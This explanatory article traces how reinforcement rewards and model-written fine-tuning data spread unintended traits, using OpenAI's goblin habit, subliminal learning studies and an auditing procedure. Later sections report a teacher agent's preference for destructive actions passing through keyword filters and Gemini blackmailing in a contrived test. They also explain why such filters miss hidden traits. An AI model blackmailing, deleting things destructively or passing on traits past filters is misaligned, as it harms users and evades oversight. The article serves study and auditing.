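A general internet trend of mentioning goblins would have affected all the personalities more evenly. The Nerdy system prompt explained part of the difference, since it told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. People who choose that personality may also ask more about fantasy games. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

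OpenAI then used Codex to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task keeps differences between tasks from distorting the result. If tasks about games earned high scores and their answers also mentioned more goblins, an average over all tasks would make goblins appear to raise scores even if they had no effect on the reward. The comparison can't show that the word itself raised the reward, because answers that mentioned creatures may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI also doesn't report how large the score differences were.

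### How the habit left the personality

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. To find out why goblins also appeared elsewhere, the company tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had gone from 20 to 60 mentions per 1,000 answers, the rate without it might have gone from 0.3 to 0.9. The second increase is tiny in absolute terms, but most of ChatGPT's responses came from outside the Nerdy personality.

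Reusing answers as training data probably made this worse. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by that model or its predecessor. If a reward has made a word more common, more of these answers contain it, and the next model learns to treat it as normal usage. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

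OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talking about creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

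OpenAI measured some links in this explanation and inferred others:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The habit grew after GPT-5.1 | Word counts in ChatGPT | Measured |
| Nerdy responses contained most of it | Shares of responses and mentions | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward favored creature answers | Matched answers from training | Measured |
| The reward made the habit grow | The preference above, and rising rates during training | Inferred |
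| The habit spread from Nerdy to other responses | Similar growth with and without the prompt | Inferred |
| Model-written data strengthened it | Many examples in GPT-5.5's data | Presence measured, effect inferred |

The most direct test would be to train the model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI reports no such test. Mentions of creatures did fall in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the personality was gone, but that change removed a prompt without altering the model. Something else in training could also have raised both rates. OpenAI's explanation is still very plausible, because otherwise it would be quite a coincidence that the reward for the most affected personality also favored creatures. OpenAI's account includes no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair.

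### Why training spreads a trait that nobody asked for

A reward doesn't have to target a trait to make it more common. Training raises the probability of a whole answer, including any features that happen to come with whatever earned the score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this "trait hitchhiking" and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can recognize from the text alone, the equation is:

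change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* is an answer's trait score, for example 1 if it mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before.

Suppose 10 percent of answers mention a goblin, and a step makes those answers 1.5 times as likely on average. The average of ω × *s* is then 0.15, so 15 percent of answers now mention a goblin. The average of ω is always 1 and the average of *s* is 0.10, so the covariance is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05.

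Soubki and colleagues first tried this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. Traits that tended to occur in good answers became more common, and those that tended to occur in bad answers became rarer. A trait that no answer had couldn't change.

They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints varied across runs, from 10 to 90 percent. To measure sycophancy, the researchers paired each of 512 other questions with two different wrong hints and checked whether the model's answer followed the hint. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in sycophancy.

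This is good accounting, but an auditor can't use it alone to forecast a habit, because calculating ω requires the model from after the step. It also doesn't explain why a step taken on Nerdy prompts changes answers to other prompts.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to a forecast. It starts from how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning and how much better than average its answers score:

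push per batch = κη × π × Ā

π is the share of answers with the behavior, Ā is their average advantage in score, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. At the same advantage, a behavior in 10 percent of answers gets ten times the push of one in 1 percent. This shows how the loop in OpenAI's account could build on itself. Fine-tuning on answers full of goblins raises π, so the next round of reinforcement learning has more to work with, and even a weak preference in the reward then has a larger effect.

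*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, another framework for the same problem. It aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the pressures themselves.

### Traits in data that never mentions them

OpenAI could find goblins in the fine-tuning data by searching for the word. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case they called subliminal learning, where a search would find nothing.

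Cloud and colleagues used a "teacher" model and a "student" model. In the usual version, a system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls, and the teacher continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune the student on the rest, without the system prompt, and ask for its favorite animal. If the student started as a copy of the same model as the teacher, it often picks the teacher's favorite. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found this in GPT-4o, models from the GPT-4.1 family and Qwen2.5-7B.

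Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), under suitable conditions, a student that learns from the teacher's outputs moves in a direction aligned with the teacher if both started with the same weights.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount **t**, and the student still has the original weights. For a given input, let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J**t**. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by:

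**s** = η Jᵀ J **t**

where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives:

**t** · **s** = η |J**t**|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's overall direction, whatever the input is about. For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with **t** = (1, 2), J = (3, −1) and η = 0.1. The outputs differ by 3 − 2 = 1, so the student's weights change by **s** = (0.3, −0.1). The second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but **t** · **s** is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is still positive.

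The guarantee doesn't hold if the models start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for many other reasons and J differs too. Even with the same starting weights, the theorem doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect. It also doesn't strictly cover a teacher whose preference for owls comes from a system prompt, since a prompt doesn't change the weights. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns an internal direction that imitates the prompt's effect.

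### When the effect appears

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how robust subliminal learning is. Much of the conflict concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The rank sets the size of the added matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 8,192.

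Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning, so they called it an artifact of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison but used the best learning rate for each rank. The effect then fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time.

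The effect therefore extends beyond middle ranks. It also extends beyond LoRA, since Tang, Anand and Paulo produced it with full fine-tuning in a small model. Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning needs far more data to produce it, and that new examples strengthen it in a way that repeating old ones does not. Penalties that keep the student close to its original weights also strengthened the effect, even though developers might expect them to prevent side effects. A team that fine-tunes with LoRA on another model's answers should probably be more concerned about subliminal learning than one that retrains every weight.

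Nief and colleagues also found that a habit can appear much less often when the test omits the system prompt used in training. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with its default system prompt, which names Qwen and Alibaba Cloud. In one set of runs with a teacher model that favored wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with that prompt but only 13 percent without a system prompt. Switching off the trained additions at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for the animals they examined. An auditor who tested without the default prompt could easily miss the habit.

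A shared base model is also a less strict requirement than Cloud and colleagues' results suggested. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained thousands of small students with different settings and counted how many favored the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The controls had learned from an unbiased teacher. The table shows some of their results, with gains in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
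|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is possible but usually weak, so an ordinary experiment could easily miss it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, for example, reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. A Qwen student chose cats 2.0 percent of the time before training with an OLMo teacher that favored cats, and 1.2 percent afterward.

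Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. In the strongest version, the copy's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8 percent. A Nemotron student, with a different base model, learned nothing measurable from the Qwen teacher.

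An auditor who knows that a team used model-written data should find out which model wrote it. If the supplier can't say, a lineage test can suggest whether the team's model is related to a suspected source model.

### What a keyword filter misses

Goblins were easy to filter because a filter can search for the word. Subliminal learning shows that a trait can also survive in statistical patterns, such as a slight excess of certain numbers, which no list of forbidden words would detect. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in several Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, so frequencies aren't the whole explanation.

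The same problem has appeared with more serious behavior. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher agent with a preference for destructive actions, such as deleting things. The researchers used keywords to filter out its destructive examples, then had another model read the rest. That model flagged only 1 of 1,200 examples, a command to purge records. The extra check didn't reduce transfer to the student agents, which averaged 35.5 percent before it and 41.8 percent after. The increase means little because results varied widely between training runs.

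Data with no forbidden words may still contain hints. Feng and colleagues discuss a related experiment by Draganov and colleagues, in which the teacher had a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, and answered ordinary questions. Filters removed every answer that referred to the country, and an AI judge told what to look for removed subtler signs. Students still acquired the preference, even from a teacher of another model family. The remaining hints were too faint for the filter to catch in single answers, but later investigators found that people and AI judges could often identify the preference by reading the remaining answers together.

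Choosing among existing answers can pass on a bias too. Feng and colleagues also tested a method that scores pairs of answers by how much a biased system prompt would make a model favor the preferred one. Training on the highest-scoring pairs does this even though the biased model wrote none of them. A team that lets a model select its training data could conceivably pass on a bias by accident, so the provenance record should name the model that selected the data as well as the one that wrote it.

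The most useful evidence for a repair comes from Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training on example answers). The team studied three unwanted behaviors in Gemini: doubt that the year was 2026, blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario, and negative emotion after being told repeatedly that it was wrong. They trained a pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data and varied which model wrote the answers. The doubts about the date and the blackmail appeared with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with the answers Olmo had originally learned from. Negative emotion declined with the new prompts, largely regardless of which model had written the answers.

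To find the prompts responsible for the date problem, the team then selected 734 where an answer mentioned a date. For the blackmail, it selected 540 where an answer involved role-play.

| Answers on the selected prompts | Answers on all other prompts | Unwanted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Appears |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Does not appear |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

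Replacing the answers worked, but deleting them did not. Deletion leaves the model with no examples of how to answer such prompts, so it seems to generalize from similar answers in the rest of the data. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning removes a bias best when the new data contradicts it.

Google DeepMind takes its results as evidence that subliminal learning was not the cause, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo's results weaken that argument a little, since some transfer can occur between different models. The mechanism may not matter much for the repair, because a team can replace the old answers without knowing exactly how they caused the habit.

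OpenAI's filter for creature words was more likely to work than most such filters because OpenAI also removed the reward that encouraged those words. The filter alone might have left the playful style that made goblins a natural choice of metaphor.

### The tracing procedure

Suppose a travel company's assistant seems to call every restaurant a "hidden gem". The auditor first counts that phrase and similar ones, such as "best-kept secret", in answers from before and after the last update. Searching for the exact phrase may not be enough, because a student model can drift from its teacher's trait to a neighboring one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found this with shades of red. The auditor should also read a sample of the answers to see whether the phrase is accurate, since some restaurants really are little known.

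Detecting a change in a rare habit takes a large sample. If the phrase appears 10 times in 10,000 answers before the update and 15 times in 10,000 afterward, the difference of 5 is no larger than its standard error (√(10 + 15) = 5). With ten times as many answers, the same rates would give counts of 100 and 150, and the difference would be about three times its standard error, which is much harder to dismiss as chance.

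She should also count how often the habit appears in both ordinary conversations and answers to direct questions, using the product's real system prompt. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in short stories and other everyday answers.

Next, to locate the habit, she groups the answers by anything that might matter, such as product, language, personality, type of request and model version. For each group, she divides the habit's rate per answer by the rate in all the other groups, as she did to get 78 for Nerdy. Where the ratio is high, she runs the same requests with and without that group's prompt to find out whether the prompt or the users' questions explain it.

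If the team has its training records, she can then take answers to the same task with and without the phrase and compare their scores from every reward signal, not just the one she suspects. She should record both the average difference and how often it is positive, because a reward that slightly favors the phrase in most datasets could have as large an effect as one that strongly favors it in a few. She can run the same comparison on a few harmless phrases to see how large a difference to expect by chance.

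The comparison gives her a likely source, which she tests by changing it alone. This takes minutes for a prompt, but a reward requires a swap test with short training runs. Checking saved versions of the model first can narrow the search. Google DeepMind compared finished Gemini models with versions that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two groups had remarkably similar results on a range of safety tests, so reinforcement learning was an unlikely source of most of those behaviors. The researchers don't claim this for other model families, and *Beam Model Technical Report* describes behaviors whose frequency changed dramatically during reinforcement learning. The travel company should therefore count how often its own model writes "hidden gem" after each stage of training.

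She searches the training data next, even if the test has already confirmed a cause, because examples of the habit may still be there when the next model is trained. She looks for the phrase and close variants of it, and records which model wrote each example, when, and with what prompt. If most of them came from one older assistant, the rest of that assistant's answers are also suspect, including those without the phrase.

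A customer who only rents the model can't do most of this. She can still count how often the habit appears, locate where it occurs and test prompts, then send the supplier the rates and a set of matched examples. These will be far more useful to the supplier's engineers than a complaint that the assistant sounds strange.

To remove the cause, the team corrects the reward or the prompt and replaces the affected training answers with good ones from a source that doesn't have the habit. If a model already in use needs an instruction to suppress the habit, the team records the instruction like any other repair and reviews it when the next model arrives. The auditor then repeats the original count on that model with the instruction switched off, because a prompt that forbids a word would also hide the word's return. The auditor therefore needs a way to run the model without the instruction, like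 the command OpenAI published to start Codex without its lines about goblins.
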